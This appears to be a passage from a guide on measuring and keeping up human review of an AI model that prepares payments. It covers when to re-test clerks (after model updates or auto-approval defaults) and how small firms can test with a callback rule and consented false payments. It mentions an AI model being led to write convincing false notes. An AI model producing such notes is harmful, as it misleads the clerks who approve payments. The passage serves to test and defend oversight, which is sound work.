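- The payment limit changes, or the number of approvals per clerk rises sharply.
- Many experienced clerks leave, or the work moves to another office.
- An attack succeeds or nearly succeeds, at the company or at a similar one.

A company can easily miss a change to a default setting because it may not have made the change itself. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, an automated check could have started approving commands at a small firm that relied on its programmers to approve each one. That may well have been an improvement, but any earlier measurement of how well the programmers reviewed commands would no longer have applied. Administrators can set the mode for their whole organisation, which would let them test a new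 mode before adopting it. Garner Health used this control to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

Some triggers require only part of the experiment. After a model update, the company could repeat only the AI security test. If the assistant fails in the same way and no more often than before, the old results for the clerks are probably still usable. The clerks need a new test if the assistant's false notes have become more convincing.

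### How to start small

A company with three clerks can't form three groups of 12, but it can still do most of the analysis on paper, starting with the task where a mistake would do the most harm.

The clerk, the finance manager and whoever looks after the assistant could draw the diagram together in an afternoon. The clerk should be there because only they know what people do when the supplier's line is busy or the manager wants everything paid by five o'clock. The group can then go through the task twice. The first time, they assume that the clerk presses "approve" without reading, as Basin and colleagues' untrained person would. If this leads to a serious loss, they can consider preventing it by design, for example with a list of confirmed accounts that the assistant can't change.

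The second time, they assume that the clerk follows one simple rule, and look for the rule that would stop the most branches. For the invoice, that rule is probably "phone the supplier, on the number in our own records, before paying a new account". One rule is easier to remember than a training course, and the company can check whether people follow it. It could ask the suppliers involved in the last 20 changes of bank details whether anyone called. If five never got a call, the company has found a serious weakness without deceiving anyone.

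The company could then run a small joint test. With each clerk's consent, it could include one false payment in a practice session and discuss it with them afterwards. Three results are far too few to estimate a miss rate, but a clerk who approves the payment can explain why it looked genuine. Several small firms that use the same assistant could also pool their results, or ask its supplier to run a larger test with clerks from all of them.
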